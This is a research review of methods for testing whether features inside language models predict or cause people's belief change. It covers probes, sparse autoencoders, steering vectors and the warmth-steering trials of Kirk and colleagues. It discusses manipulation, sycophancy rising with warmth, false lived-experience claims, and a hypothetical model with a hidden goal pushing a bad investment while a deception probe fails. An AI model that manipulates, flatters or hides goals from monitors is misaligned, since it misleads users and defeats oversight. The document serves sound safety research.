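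The method also depends on some strong assumptions:

- It must be possible to change the feature while leaving the other influential properties alone. This is plausible for one sentence about guilt, but harder to imagine for a strategy that shapes a whole conversation.
- Texts with similar summaries must sometimes have the feature and sometimes lack it. Estimated probabilities close to 0 or 1 are a sign that this has failed.
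- The same prompt must always produce the same text, because random word choices could introduce differences that the representation doesn't capture.
- Whether a text has the feature must not depend on the reader. Imai and Nakamura have an extension for features that people perceive differently, which would matter for manipulation.

In simulations, the method had less bias than earlier ones, and on the real biographies it showed that military experience had a significant effect on ratings. Military experience is a property of the text, and the activations only help to adjust for other properties, so the result doesn't validate any internal feature.

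Researchers could adapt the method by defining the feature as a high reading on a probe. They would then be estimating the effect of whatever property of the text the probe detects, if the assumptions hold. They would naturally start with single messages, since in a conversation the text also depends on what the person says. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) describes Nakamura and Imai's newer extension of the method to sequences of text features and their positions, which may make longer exchanges easier to study.

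### Searching for features that predict a response

Researchers can also start from the human response and look for features that predict it. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) do this in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* with a method called HypotheSAEs. They train an SAE on text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each summarise a whole text. They then select the features that best predict an outcome, such as clicks on a headline, and have a language model describe each one. A description such as "mentions being surprised or shocked" becomes a hypothesis about what attracts clicks.

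The selection step can use LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero, leaving only a few of the thousands of features. Movva and colleagues applied the method to headlines and to differences between the parties in US congressional speeches. To study persuasion, researchers could use people's later beliefs in place of clicks, and the activations of the model that wrote the messages in place of text embeddings.

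A surviving feature predicts the response but may not cause it. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) gives the example of mentions of national parks, which predict a politician's party because public land is unevenly distributed across the states. In a persuasion study, the method might select "mentions pensions" only because people were easiest to persuade in the conversations about pensions.

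Xu and colleagues' main remedy is to subtract the average for each topic from both the features and the outcome, so that the regression compares texts within a topic. They also give more weight to rare topics. In one test on artificial data, where the relevant topics were rare in one of the two sets of texts, this raised the F1 score from 0.23 to 0.53. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a method for finding the true differences without adding false ones.)

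Subtracting averages fails if a feature has opposite effects in different topics. An appeal to fear might persuade people about investments but put them off health supplements, and the two effects could cancel out. For such cases, Xu and colleagues let each feature have a different weight in each topic. This was the only method they tested that recovered opposite effects, but it requires estimating many more weights and did poorly when the relevant topics were rare.

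With so many features, some will predict the outcome by chance, so *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) pairs large-scale searches with statistical tests designed for many hypotheses. A feature that predicts preferences would also need a separate test against belief, because someone may prefer a response without believing it. *Position* (2025), a paper on using SAEs for discovery, describes research that found features of model responses that predict human judgements in preference data. These judgements included a surprising preference for toxic responses.

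### Do probes keep their meaning over many turns?

Pooling readings across turns assumes that a reading of 2 means roughly the same at turn 1 as at turn 10. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tracked probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models, using 100 ten-turn conversations per model with a simulated user. The average reading changed significantly between the first and last turn in 28 of the 32 model-concept pairs. Averaged over the models, the wellbeing reading fell by 0.63 standard deviations and impulsivity rose by 0.64.

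This drift could mean that the models' tone changed or that the probes stopped working. To check, Martorell and Bianchi told the models to respond, for example, as happily or as sadly as possible. They then removed the instruction and read the probe on each response. After the first turn, the probes still gave higher scores to the response with more of the measured quality in all 32 combinations, and the difference was significant in 31. The gap was somewhat smaller than at the first turn for interest (2.4 standard deviations instead of 3.2) and impulsivity (1.9 instead of 2.5).

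So these probes mostly kept their meaning, but their typical level changed from turn to turn. A reading that is high for turn 1 might be ordinary for turn 10. Researchers can account for this by comparing readings from the same turn or including the turn number in the analysis.

Martorell and Bianchi also found that asking the model to rate its own state shifted the probe reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the reading after the user's ordinary next message. A question about the length of the last response shifted it just as much. Researchers who want to track a person's belief during a conversation should therefore collect the ratings outside the chat, so that the model doesn't process the questions.

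Probes for truth and ethics seem less stable. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied a "factuality" direction in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. In an empty context, the direction separated true answers from false ones. After a conversation in which the model made unusual claims about chakras and eventually described itself as a god, false answers to questions on that subject scored as more factual than true ones. Scores for general science questions stayed roughly the same.

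Gemma was only reading the chakra conversation, from a script written by another model, so using a reader model doesn't avoid the problem. Steering could also have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. The reversal was much weaker after a clearly fictional story, and a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed little change.

There were only a few of these conversations, mostly involving role play, and ordinary advice may disrupt a probe much less. But a model with a hidden goal is also playing a role. If it promotes a bad investment for ten turns, a probe for false statements might start to classify its false claims about that investment as true. The probe would then fail in the conversations where people were most likely to be misled.

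Martorell and Bianchi's results don't rule this out, because they studied different concepts in mostly everyday conversations. Anyone using a manipulation probe should check it on the kind of conversation their own experiment uses. One way is to take sentences that human raters have already labelled manipulative or harmless, insert them at early and late turns, and see whether the probe separates the two kinds equally well at both points.

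## What happens to people when researchers strengthen or weaken a feature?

When researchers strengthened a direction for warmth in a chatbot, people who talked to it for a month found it more engaging, were sadder when conversations ended, and were slightly more inclined to believe that AI is conscious. A moderate increase often had more effect than a large one. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports these results from two trials. No other published trial appears to have randomised steering strength and measured the effect on people.

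### Why randomising is stronger than matching

In the matching design, researchers can't control when a feature is active. A lonely person may draw warmer replies from a chatbot and grow attached to it more easily, so a warmth feature could predict attachment without contributing to it. If researchers randomly assign each participant a steering strength, loneliness can't influence the assignment, so any difference in outcomes beyond chance must come from the steering.

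With Y(λ) for the outcome a person would have at steering strength λ, the trial estimates

effect of λ = average of [Y(λ) − Y(0)]

A trial that varies the steering strength λ measures the combined effect of everything in the model's behaviour that changes with λ. Suppose that strengthening a "warmth" vector makes a reply 2 units warmer and 1 unit more flattering, but also removes 2 facts. If a reader's rating rises by 1 point per unit of warmth and 3 per unit of flattery, and falls by 1 point per missing fact, the total effect is 2 + 3 − 2 = 3 points. The trial would correctly find an effect of 3 points, but only 2 of them come from warmth. Attributing all 3 to warmth assumes that steering affects people only through warmth.

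The effect of steering also includes changes in the person's behaviour. Someone who gets a warm reply may start talking about her divorce instead of her tax return, and the model will respond to that. Researchers can't remove this part of the effect by comparing only the conversations in which people opened up, because the steering helped determine in which conversations they did.

In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at the UK's AI Security Institute, Gausen gives a more general reason for running trials: how well an argument works depends on who reads it, what they already thought, and how long they have been talking to the model. The institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes two years of this research, covering dozens of studies and over 80,000 participants. The trials by Kirk and colleagues, several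 of whom work at the institute, are the part of this research that links human outcomes to a change inside the model.

### How the researchers trained the vector

Kirk and colleagues wanted a vector for "relationship-seeking", which they define as a combination of human-like cues and attempts to build a relationship. The cues include humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience. The attempts include confiding in the user and signalling personal investment in them.

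The researchers had three language models write test conversations, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a cold, formal one. Another model graded the conversations for quality, and the researchers kept the 89 per cent that scored at least 7 out of 10. They split each long conversation into several examples, with one pair of replies for each of the model's turns, which gave 16,141 examples in total. They held back 245 for testing.

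The researchers left the weights of the language model alone and trained only the vector, using a method called bidirectional preference optimisation. It depends on how much steering changes the probability of a reply:

gain(reply) = log P(reply, steered) − log P(reply, unsteered)

At each step of training, the method either adds the vector (d = +1) or subtracts it (d = −1), at random, and adjusts it to reduce the average of

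−log σ(dβ × [gain(warm reply) − gain(cold reply)])

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number into one between 0 and 1. β controls how far the steered model can depart from the original, and the researchers set it to 0.1. In words, adding the vector should make the warm reply more likely relative to the cold one, and subtracting it should do the reverse.

An untrained vector of zeros changes nothing, so both gains are 0 and the loss is −log(0.5) ≈ 0.69. Suppose that after training, adding the vector gives the warm reply a gain of 12 and the cold reply a gain of −8. The difference is 20, which β scales down to 2, and the loss falls to −log(0.88) ≈ 0.13.

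Training always added or subtracted exactly one copy of the vector. The objective doesn't guarantee that half a copy makes the model about half as warm, so the researchers had to check.

### Choosing a vector and calibrating the dose

The researchers trained vectors at nine layers of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, and at seven layers of the 8-billion-parameter version, saving each vector at three stages of training. They first used automatic measures to find strengths at which the text stayed coherent. GPT-4o then scored the output for relationship-seeking and coherence, and the researchers chose the vector that best balanced control over relationship-seeking with coherence. That vector acts on layer 31 of the larger model.

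They also compared steering with prompting. Llama's relationship-seeking score rose 2.39 points, on a scale from 1 to 10, for each unit of steering strength. When prompts described matching levels of warmth, the score rose 1.83 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.78 for GPT-4o. The comparison used different models, so it doesn't show that steering controls Llama better than prompting would.

A second test is more relevant to a trial, because if participants can make a cold chatbot friendly just by asking, they no longer receive the dose the researchers assigned. Kirk and colleagues simulated users who asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, for example by telling the model to talk like a close friend. The steered model's score moved by less than 0.25 points. Requests for less warmth lowered the prompted models' scores by 3.9 to 4.5 points, and the unsteered Llama's score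 shifted by 4.2.

This is an advantage of steering, but the researchers report it for strengths of −1.5 and +1.5, which they did not use in the trials. A participant could probably override steering more easily at a strength of 0.5.

The calibration study had 297 participants. Each rated three prewritten conversations (one from the unsteered model, one with negative steering and one with positive), then had a live conversation at a random steering strength. They used six scales for relationship-seeking, such as cold to warm and tool to friend, and three for coherence. They also ranked sets of replies and models by how relationship-seeking they seemed.

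Between −1 and +1, perceived relationship-seeking rose steadily with steering strength, and coherence had no significant linear trend. Coherence could have fallen at both extremes without producing a linear trend, but the researchers had also tested −1.5 and +1.5, noticed possible degradation there, and left those strengths out of the trials. The result is better evidence about the model's behaviour than the emotion ratings Diallo and colleagues collected, because people saw the vector's effects in both directions and in live conversation.

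### The two trials

In the longer trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a steering strength of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. They also randomised whether people discussed emotional and personal matters or UK policy, and whether the model could remember earlier conversations. In the other trial, 1,506 people from the same pool had one session under the same kinds of conditions and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

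In the longer trial, 91 per cent of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation reached the end, and the researchers found no sign that dropout differed between conditions. Every participant had a button for reporting harm, and nobody used it to report anything serious.

The main results compare everyone in the two positive steering conditions (0.5 and 1) to everyone in the two negative ones (−0.5 and −1). Figures are points on a 0–100 scale unless marked otherwise.

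| Outcome in the four-week trial | Warm minus cold | 95% interval, or p-value where the text gives no interval |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.40 | 5.35 to 9.45 |
| How likeable it was | +5.44 | 3.42 to 7.46 |
| How helpful it was | +0.22 | −1.85 to 2.29 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.04 | p < 0.001 |
| Feeling understood by the model | +10.34 | p < 0.001 |
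| Seeing the model as a friend more than a tool | +14.48 | 11.67 to 17.28 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 | 3.20 to 8.46 |
| Impression that AI seems conscious | +11.01 | p < 0.001 |
| Belief that AI is conscious | +4.93 | p < 0.001 |
| Emotional health (standard deviations) | −0.02 | −0.10 to 0.06 |
| Social health (standard deviations) | +0.05 | −0.04 to 0.13 |

People rated the warm models about 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but the gap shrank over the month to about 4 points by the twentieth. Ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold models rose by 0.19. A trial of one conversation would have overstated the lasting appeal of warmth.

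Sadness at the end of the week, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress, rose instead, by an average of 1.92 points per week. It rose faster with warmer steering, although most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. People also felt less understood as the weeks went on, especially by the warmer models. The researchers interpret this combination as "wanting" that persists while "liking" declines, a pattern familiar from addiction research.

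The researchers also sorted people by whether their liking and their sadness rose or fell over the month. In 23.4 per cent of participants, liking fell while sadness rose. Some people will land in this group through random variation in their ratings, so the randomised comparison is more informative. The researchers estimate that for every 20 people who used a warm model instead of a cold one, one more showed the pattern (p = 0.012, one-sided test).

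To check the ratings against behaviour, the researchers told participants at the end that the servers would shut down and offered them the chance to say goodbye to the model. Pay was fixed, so those who accepted were not paid for the extra time. In the longer trial, 44 per cent accepted, with no significant difference between the warm and cold models. Goodbyes were most common with moderately warm models and also fairly common with the coldest. The researchers suggest that people were curious how such a functional system would handle a farewell, in which case the choice measures something besides attachment.

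Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional or social health, and the intervals rule out an average change of more than about 0.13 standard deviations in either direction. It improved people's mood straight after a conversation by 2.89 points (1.67 to 4.12) compared with the cold models, but this benefit also faded over the month.

After a single session, steering had no significant effect on people's later intentions to seek AI companionship or on their beliefs about AI consciousness. Kirk and colleagues report the same estimate, +0.63 points, for both outcomes but with different p-values (0.476 and 0.569), so one of the figures may be a copying error. If the consciousness estimate is right, the 95 per cent interval calculated from its p-value is roughly −1.5 to 2.8, well below the 4.93 points after a month. This suggests that repeated exposure matters, but the researchers did not randomly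 assign people to the single-session or month-long trial, so the comparison between trials is weaker evidence than the comparisons within each.

### Why more of the feature did not always mean more influence

For engagement, attachment and the intention to seek companionship, the effect usually peaked at a strength of 0.5 and was smaller at 1. Kirk and colleagues fitted curves with terms in λ, λ² and λ³, and typically found a positive first term with negative terms after it. An invented example of this shape is

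outcome = 6λ − 2λ² − 4λ³

| Steering strength | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome relative to the unsteered model | −4 | −3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Comparing warm with cold here gives an average of 1 minus an average of −3.5, or 4.5 points. Most of that gap exists because the cold models did badly. A reader who took 4.5 as the effect of making an ordinary chatbot warmer would be far off, since the gain over the unsteered model is 2 points at a strength of 0.5 and nothing at 1. The published contrasts need the same care, because they leave out the group with no steering. (The researchers focused on the steered groups partly because users could so easily change the unsteered model's style.)

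In this example, a trial with only two groups, at 0 and 1, would show no effect. In a matching study with readings spread evenly between 0 and 1, fitting a straight line would give a slope of only 0.4 points, because the rise and the fall nearly cancel out. A developer who noticed excessive warmth and turned it down from 1 to 0.5 would increase attachment. Researchers therefore need to test several strengths in a trial and include a curved term in the analysis. Even with five strengths, they can locate a peak only roughly. If 0.5 has the largest effect of those tested, the true maximum could be anywhere between 0 and 1.

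The location matters because ordinary chatbots may already be near it. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score the replies of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that the median 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as their Llama at a strength of 0.28 (interval 0.22 to 0.39). This result compares the models' replies, not their activations, and predates the current generation of models.

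A curve like this could come from how the model responds to steering or from how people respond to the text. *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (2026) found that moderate steering reduced an unwanted way of responding in several models, but stronger steering partly brought it back. A human trial of those models could therefore produce a curve even if every reader reacted in direct proportion to the amount of that behavior in the text.

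That explanation fits the warmth trials less well, because participants in the calibration study found the model steadily more relationship-seeking as the strength rose to 1. Kirk and colleagues compare the reaction to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people can feel at a robot that looks almost human. A chatbot that professes deep feelings after two messages might seem insincere. The trials don't test this explanation against others, such as irritation at long, gushing replies.

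A straight line, rather than the curve, best fit the effect of steering on people's belief that AI is conscious. The strongest steering therefore had the largest effect on this belief, which was the outcome closest to persuasion. Researchers can't assume that the steering strength that maximises liking also maximises belief change.

### Did steering persuade anyone?

The shift in beliefs about consciousness is the closest published evidence on whether steering a feature changes what people believe. The researchers combined answers to five questions about whether AI is actually conscious, has emotions, is aware of itself, and can feel hurt or pleased. They asked these only at the end, so we can't tell how much, or in which direction, each person's beliefs changed. Randomisation still makes the comparison between groups fair, though an earlier rating would have made it more precise.

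Nobody instructed the model to argue that AI is conscious. People may have drawn that conclusion from its tone or from statements it made about itself. The vector promoted claims of lived experience, and a chatbot's claim to have had a childhood by the sea, for example, would be false whether or not AI can be conscious. There would be a good case for calling the shift deception if such claims caused it, but a weaker one if people simply found it natural to attribute feelings to a friendly speaker. Researchers could test this by removing false biographical claims from the replies while keeping the warmth.

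The longer trial also tested persuasion more directly. In the conversations about policy, Kirk and colleagues told the model to argue for a particular side, and participants rated their support for the policy before and after. Because steering strength was random, the data can be used to test whether a warmer model is more persuasive. Participants also had weekly discussions about moral dilemmas and about giving part of a £5 bonus to charity. The researchers preregistered analyses of these outcomes but left the results for a separate paper, so the effect of steering strength on policy support remains unpublished.

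An analysis could extend the usual equation:

later support = a + b × earlier support + f(λ) + u + e

Here f(λ) is a curve over the five strengths, and the other terms mean the same as before. The policy group had about 1,000 people, who each had up to 20 conversations. The first conversation would give the cleanest estimate, because participants chose their own topics and a month with a warm or cold chatbot might change their choices. The model argued for the same side at every strength, so f(λ) would measure what warmth adds to the advocacy's effect, not the effect of the advocacy itself.

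Gausen treats relationship-seeking, persuasion and deception as three capabilities that often work together, as when a model uses rapport to persuade someone more effectively. The policy ratings could test that idea. The published outcomes show that the vector affects attachment and some beliefs about AI, but not whether it makes people easier to persuade about other topics.

### How far the result applies to a manipulation feature

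Kirk and colleagues trained their vector to produce warmth, rather than finding a feature in the model, labelling it "manipulation" and testing it. The strict definition used by Barez and colleagues also requires a feature to predict when the concept is present, but the trials tested only the effects of adding the vector. To use the vector as a monitor, a developer would need to show that its reading rises in ordinary conversations when the model becomes more relationship-seeking.

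Increasing the model's warmth also increased its sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Its average score on a sycophancy benchmark rose from 36.9 per cent at a strength of −1.5 to 88.6 per cent at +1.5. The trials used a narrower range, from −1 to +1, but if the rise were even, the difference across that range would still be large, at about 34 percentage points. People may have liked the warmer models, or grown attached to them, partly because those models agreed with them. Participants also thought that the warm models remembered more about them (by 8.93 points), even when the models had no memory of earlier conversations.

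Other abilities changed much less. Scores on knowledge and reasoning tests varied by a point or two between −1 and +1, and mathematics scores ranged from 89.4 to 94.2 per cent, so the results probably don't reflect a general loss of competence. To separate warmth from sycophancy, researchers could train a second vector for agreeing with the user and randomise both. Comparing the four combinations of low and high levels would show the effect of each trait when the other is low, and whether the two reinforce each other.

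Steering may also push the model into a state it never reaches by itself. Suppose its reading along a direction ranges from 1 to 5 in ordinary conversation, and steering raises it to 9. The trial would then measure the effect of a state that users never encounter, even if the text looked natural. Researchers can check for this by reporting how the steered readings compare with the ordinary range. A reading within that range makes the problem less likely but doesn't rule it out, because steering can still combine ordinary values in a way that never occurs naturally.

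All the human data come from UK adults whom the researchers paid to keep talking to one open model. Outside a study, someone who found a chatbot cold or cloying could stop using it. A similar vector in a larger model might affect the text differently, so each model would at least need its own calibration study.

### What a random direction would add

Adding any large vector to a model's activations may disturb its writing, so researchers can't isolate the effect of the chosen direction by comparing only against a control group with no steering. They can add another group that uses a model steered at the same layer with a random vector of the same length. Each activation in Llama-3.1-70B has 8,192 numbers, enough that a random vector would be almost unrelated to the chosen one. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, would typically be about 0.01.

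The warmth trials didn't report such a control, but steering in both directions does part of the same job. If a disturbance harms the text equally whether the researchers add or subtract the vector, it cancels out when they compare +λ with −λ. The response at each strength splits into two parts:

directional part = [Y(λ) − Y(−λ)] / 2

common part = [Y(λ) + Y(−λ)] / 2 − Y(0)

In the invented example, the directional part at a strength of 1 is (0 + 4)/2 = +2, and the common part is (0 − 4)/2 − 0 = −2. The warmth adds 2 points, but an effect that occurs in both directions subtracts 2.

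A random-direction group would help to explain the effect that warm and cold steering had in common. If random steering of the same size also lowered the outcome by 2 points, the decline from 0.5 to 1 could be a side effect of disturbing the model. If it had no effect, the decline would more likely be a reaction to extreme warmth and coldness. The lack of this control in Kirk and colleagues' study therefore casts more doubt on the interpretation of the curve than on the finding that warm and cold models affected people differently.

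Researchers should use several random directions, in case one happens to change the text noticeably. Random directions can also be too weak a control, because a model may barely respond to a direction that matches nothing it has learned. A vector for an unrelated quality, such as formality or humour, would be a stricter control. If a supposed manipulation vector changed people's beliefs no more than a humour vector did, there would be little reason to attribute the change to manipulation.

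The longer trial had about 400 people at each steering strength, so adding a control group for each of the four nonzero strengths would require about 1,600 more. Researchers could recruit fewer participants by first having raters compare the texts, then including one control group in the trial, at the highest strength.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses a run with the steering strength set to zero as its control. This checks whether the steering software reproduces the model's original responses, which is worth doing before any trial. But the run adds no vector, so it can't show what adding an arbitrary vector would do.

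### When steering is unreliable

Steering that works on average can fail in individual conversations. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied this in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Earlier research had found that the same method worked well for some of these behaviours and poorly for others, and that on some questions it moved the model away from the intended behaviour.

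The method takes pairs of examples with and without a behaviour, subtracts one activation from the other in each pair, and averages the differences. Braun found that steering was more reliable when the differences pointed in similar directions. For example, with two numbers per activation, the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1) average to (3, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with that average. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) average to (1, 0), which represents neither of them well, because each has a similarity of only 0.32 with it.

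Steering also worked better when the activations for examples with and without the behaviour were clearly separated along the vector. Researchers can calculate both measures from the training data before they recruit anyone. Braun concludes that steering tends to fail when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. Manipulation could easily be such a case, because guilt trips, false deadlines and selective facts may have little in common inside the model. A vector averaged over all of them might not steer any of them reliably.

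Unreliable steering dilutes the effect measured in a randomised trial, though the trial is still valid. Suppose a vector works as intended in 70 per cent of conversations, does nothing in 10 per cent and has an equal and opposite effect in 20 per cent. If the intended change moves people by 6 points, the average effect will be 0.7 × 6 − 0.2 × 6 = 3 points. Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many people. If the reversals are concentrated in certain topics, the average may also hide groups of people whom the steering moved in the wrong direction.

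How well steering works also depends on the kind of behaviour. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering matched or beat prompting for personality traits and misaligned behaviour, but did much worse at making a model imitate public figures, which requires specific knowledge. Coherence across all the tests averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Warmth is a personality trait, and Kirk and colleagues selected their vector partly for coherence, so their good results may not carry over to a hastily built vector for a more complicated strategy.

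Researchers still choose the steering strength largely by trial and error. Too little steering has no useful effect, and too much degrades the text. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) aims to replace this trial and error with a theory of how strength changes the model's word probabilities. Researchers also have to decide which text to take the activations from. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compares vectors built from prompts alone, answers alone, or both, using either the last token or the average over all tokens.

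Two vectors with the same label can be quite different. Braun compared seven types of training prompt and found that they produced vectors with distinct directions but similar overall performance. Vectors that perform similarly on two-choice questions may still have different side effects in a long conversation, so a trial result applies to the particular vector, layer and strength the researchers used.

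Researchers should rate a sample of conversations from the trial itself, at every steering strength, rather than rely only on a calibration study, because participants may raise subjects that the calibration never covered. If a trial of a manipulation vector found no change in belief, those ratings would show whether people had resisted manipulative text or had never received any.

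## Why can a feature seem to predict influence when it does not, or miss it when it does?

A feature can seem to predict influence because something else, such as the topic, affects both its activity and people's beliefs. It can also match the outcome by chance, which is likely if researchers search through thousands of features. Researchers can miss a real link if the measurements are noisy, if the feature hardly varies, or if its effects on different people cancel out. Even a real link may have nothing to do with manipulation, because honest evidence also changes people's minds.

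### Confounding by topic, condition and person

A confounder is something that affects both the feature and the outcome. Suppose 200 people talk to a model, half about savings accounts and half about vaccination. A feature labelled "false urgency" responds to words like "rate" and "deadline", so it is usually high in the savings conversations. If people are also easier to persuade about savings, the difference in topic can make the feature seem to predict influence.

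| Average belief change | Feature low | Feature high |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | 10 points (20 people) | 10 points (80 people) |
| Vaccination | 2 points (80 people) | 2 points (20 people) |
| Both topics together | 3.6 points | 8.4 points |

The feature makes no difference within either topic, but someone who pooled the conversations would find 4.8 points more change when the feature was high. The same table could arise if the rows were two experimental conditions, such as a model with a hidden goal and one without. Comparing conversations that share a topic and a condition avoids this problem.

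People's starting beliefs can differ a lot between topics. *The Hidden Puppet Master* reports that, in the PUPPET data, the statement people rated accounted for 23.1 per cent of the variation in their starting beliefs. A feature that only identified the statement could therefore have a correlation of up to 0.48 (the square root of 0.231) with those beliefs, which limit how far people can move.

A person's openness is harder to deal with. Curious people might change their minds anyway, and they may also draw more enthusiastic replies from a chatbot, just as lonely people may draw warmer ones. The personality probes that Jaipersaud and colleagues trained suggest that a supposed manipulation feature could partly reflect the person's personality. Researchers can measure openness before the conversation and include it in the analysis. It also helps to measure the feature only on the model's first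 message and to assign the steering strength at random.

Random assignment doesn't isolate the feature from other properties of the text. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) steer models with SAE features to produce texts that differ in one concept, but warn that steering probably shifts related properties too. Researchers could adjust for those properties using an embedding of each text, but as with the summaries that Imai and Nakamura use, the embedding may be too detailed to leave comparable texts with and without the concept, or too crude to capture the properties that matter.

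As a remedy, Feldman and colleagues propose measuring how strongly each finished text expresses the concept, subtracting from the embedding whatever that measurement predicts, and using the remainder as the control. In partly simulated data, this gave more accurate estimates than controlling for the full embedding. But if guilt-laden messages are also longer, the subtraction removes the part of length that goes with guilt. In a simple linear regression, the adjusted estimate would then be just as biased by length as the unadjusted one.

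*Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) proposes using SAE features as the controls. Researchers can then read the feature labels to see what they are adjusting for, but the features must capture every confounder in the text.

Adjustment can also hide a real effect. If a guilt appeal works by making people anxious, comparing only people who ended up equally anxious would remove the effect researchers are looking for. Researchers can more safely adjust for things settled before the message, such as the topic, the condition and the earlier rating.

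### How noise hides a real link

Random error in either measurement makes a correlation look weaker than it is. The usual formula for this attenuation is

expected observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of feature × reliability of outcome)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measurement that reflects real differences; the rest is error (Krajcsi, 2026, *Reliability and statistical power*). For example, if real differences between conversations contribute 4 to the variance of a feature's readings and error contributes 1, the reliability is 4/5 = 0.8.

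For illustration, take a true correlation of 0.20, a feature reliability of 0.8 and an outcome reliability of 0.6. The expected correlation is 0.20 × √0.48, or about 0.14. The statistical power of a study is its chance of detecting a link that exists. For 80 per cent power at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of people needed is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² / correlation²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the desired power. Researchers would need about 200 people with perfect measurements, but they need about 400 with the noisy ones.

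Change scores are often less reliable than the ratings behind them, so an outcome reliability of 0.6 is plausible even when the ratings themselves are more reliable. If the earlier and later ratings each have a reliability of 0.88, have equal spreads and correlate at 0.7, the reliability of the change score is (0.88 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.7) = 0.6. Subtracting one rating from the other removes much of what they share, which is mostly real differences of opinion, but keeps the errors from both.

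*The reliability paradox*, a study of well-known psychological tasks, found this pattern in a test of attention. In one of its samples, response times with and without distracting symbols had reliabilities of 0.66 and 0.74, but the difference between them had a reliability of 0.40. Adjusting for the earlier score instead of subtracting it sometimes improves reliability.

The best remedy is usually to ask more questions. If researchers average the changes on three equally good questions about the same belief, reliability rises from 0.6 to about 0.82. They then need about 300 people instead of about 400, and the two extra questions cost much less than 100 extra participants would.

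Noise can also make published results look too strong. In a study of 100 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.20 to be significant. If the expected correlation is 0.14, every significant positive result will be at least 40 per cent too high. Journals that publish only significant results would then overstate the correlation, even though noise weakens correlations on average.

### Searching through thousands of features

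An SAE may have tens of thousands of features. If researchers test 10,000 features unrelated to belief change, about 500 will pass a significance test at the 5 per cent level by chance, and a feature that is related to belief change would be hard to pick out from them.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, here from 0.05 to 0.000005. This keeps the chance of even one false positive at 5 per cent or less. In the formula for sample size, 1.96 becomes 4.56, so the number of people needed to detect the correlation of 0.14 rises from about 400 to about 1,500. That number grows slowly as more tests are added. Trying three ways of pooling each feature would make 30,000 tests but raise it only to about 1,650.

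In a dataset the size of PUPPET, with 1,035 conversations, the chance of detecting the same correlation would be about 47 per cent in a corrected search of 10,000 features and about 99 per cent for a single feature chosen in advance.

Even a short list of tests can produce false positives. Akbulut and colleagues reported that some manipulative cues were correlated with more belief change and others with less, but they described the analysis as exploratory and did not correct for the number of tests. Eight cues and four outcomes allow up to 32 correlations, and chance alone would make one or two of them significant. They had enough data to test only the more common cues, so they ran fewer tests than that, but the results for individual cues still need confirmation.

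Researchers can instead choose features on one sample and test them on another. The drawback, as *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) acknowledges, is that each step uses only part of the data. For example, researchers might split 1,500 people in half, keep the ten most predictive of 10,000 features from the first half, and test those ten on the second half with a Bonferroni correction. If only one feature is genuine, it has about a 70 per cent chance of reaching the top ten and then an 84 per cent chance of passing the test. Its overall chance of being detected is about 59 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for a corrected search of the full sample.

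Splitting is still useful because researchers can explore the first sample freely, for example by trying different layers, reading transcripts and discarding features with doubtful labels, without invalidating the final test. The first sample also doesn't have to include measured belief change. If researchers choose one feature using text that people have labelled as manipulative, they need only about 400 people to test whether it predicts belief.

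The method for choosing features can select ones that are hard to test. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) divided 1,200 text sequences into separate sets for training an SAE, scoring its features and testing them. Its first scoring rule favoured features tied to rare tokens. The main tokens for the twelve top-scoring features appeared only 3 to 29 times in the held-out text, which was too few for the planned test.

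A similar rule could easily mislead a study of persuasion. Suppose 10 per cent of people change their rating by more than 30 points. If a feature is active in just three conversations, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all three people changed their rating that much by coincidence. Among 10,000 such features, about ten would look like perfect predictors of large changes. Researchers can prevent this by setting a minimum number of conversations in which a feature must be active.

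A less strict alternative to Bonferroni is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported features. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) does this by giving each feature a "knockoff", an artificial copy that relates to the other features in the same way but contains no extra information about the outcome. A feature counts as a discovery only if it predicts the outcome better than its copy by a large enough margin. The paper reports 129 discoveries at a false discovery rate of 10 per cent, so about 13 of them could be false. That may be acceptable for a list of candidates, but not for a single feature that a company plans to use as a monitor.

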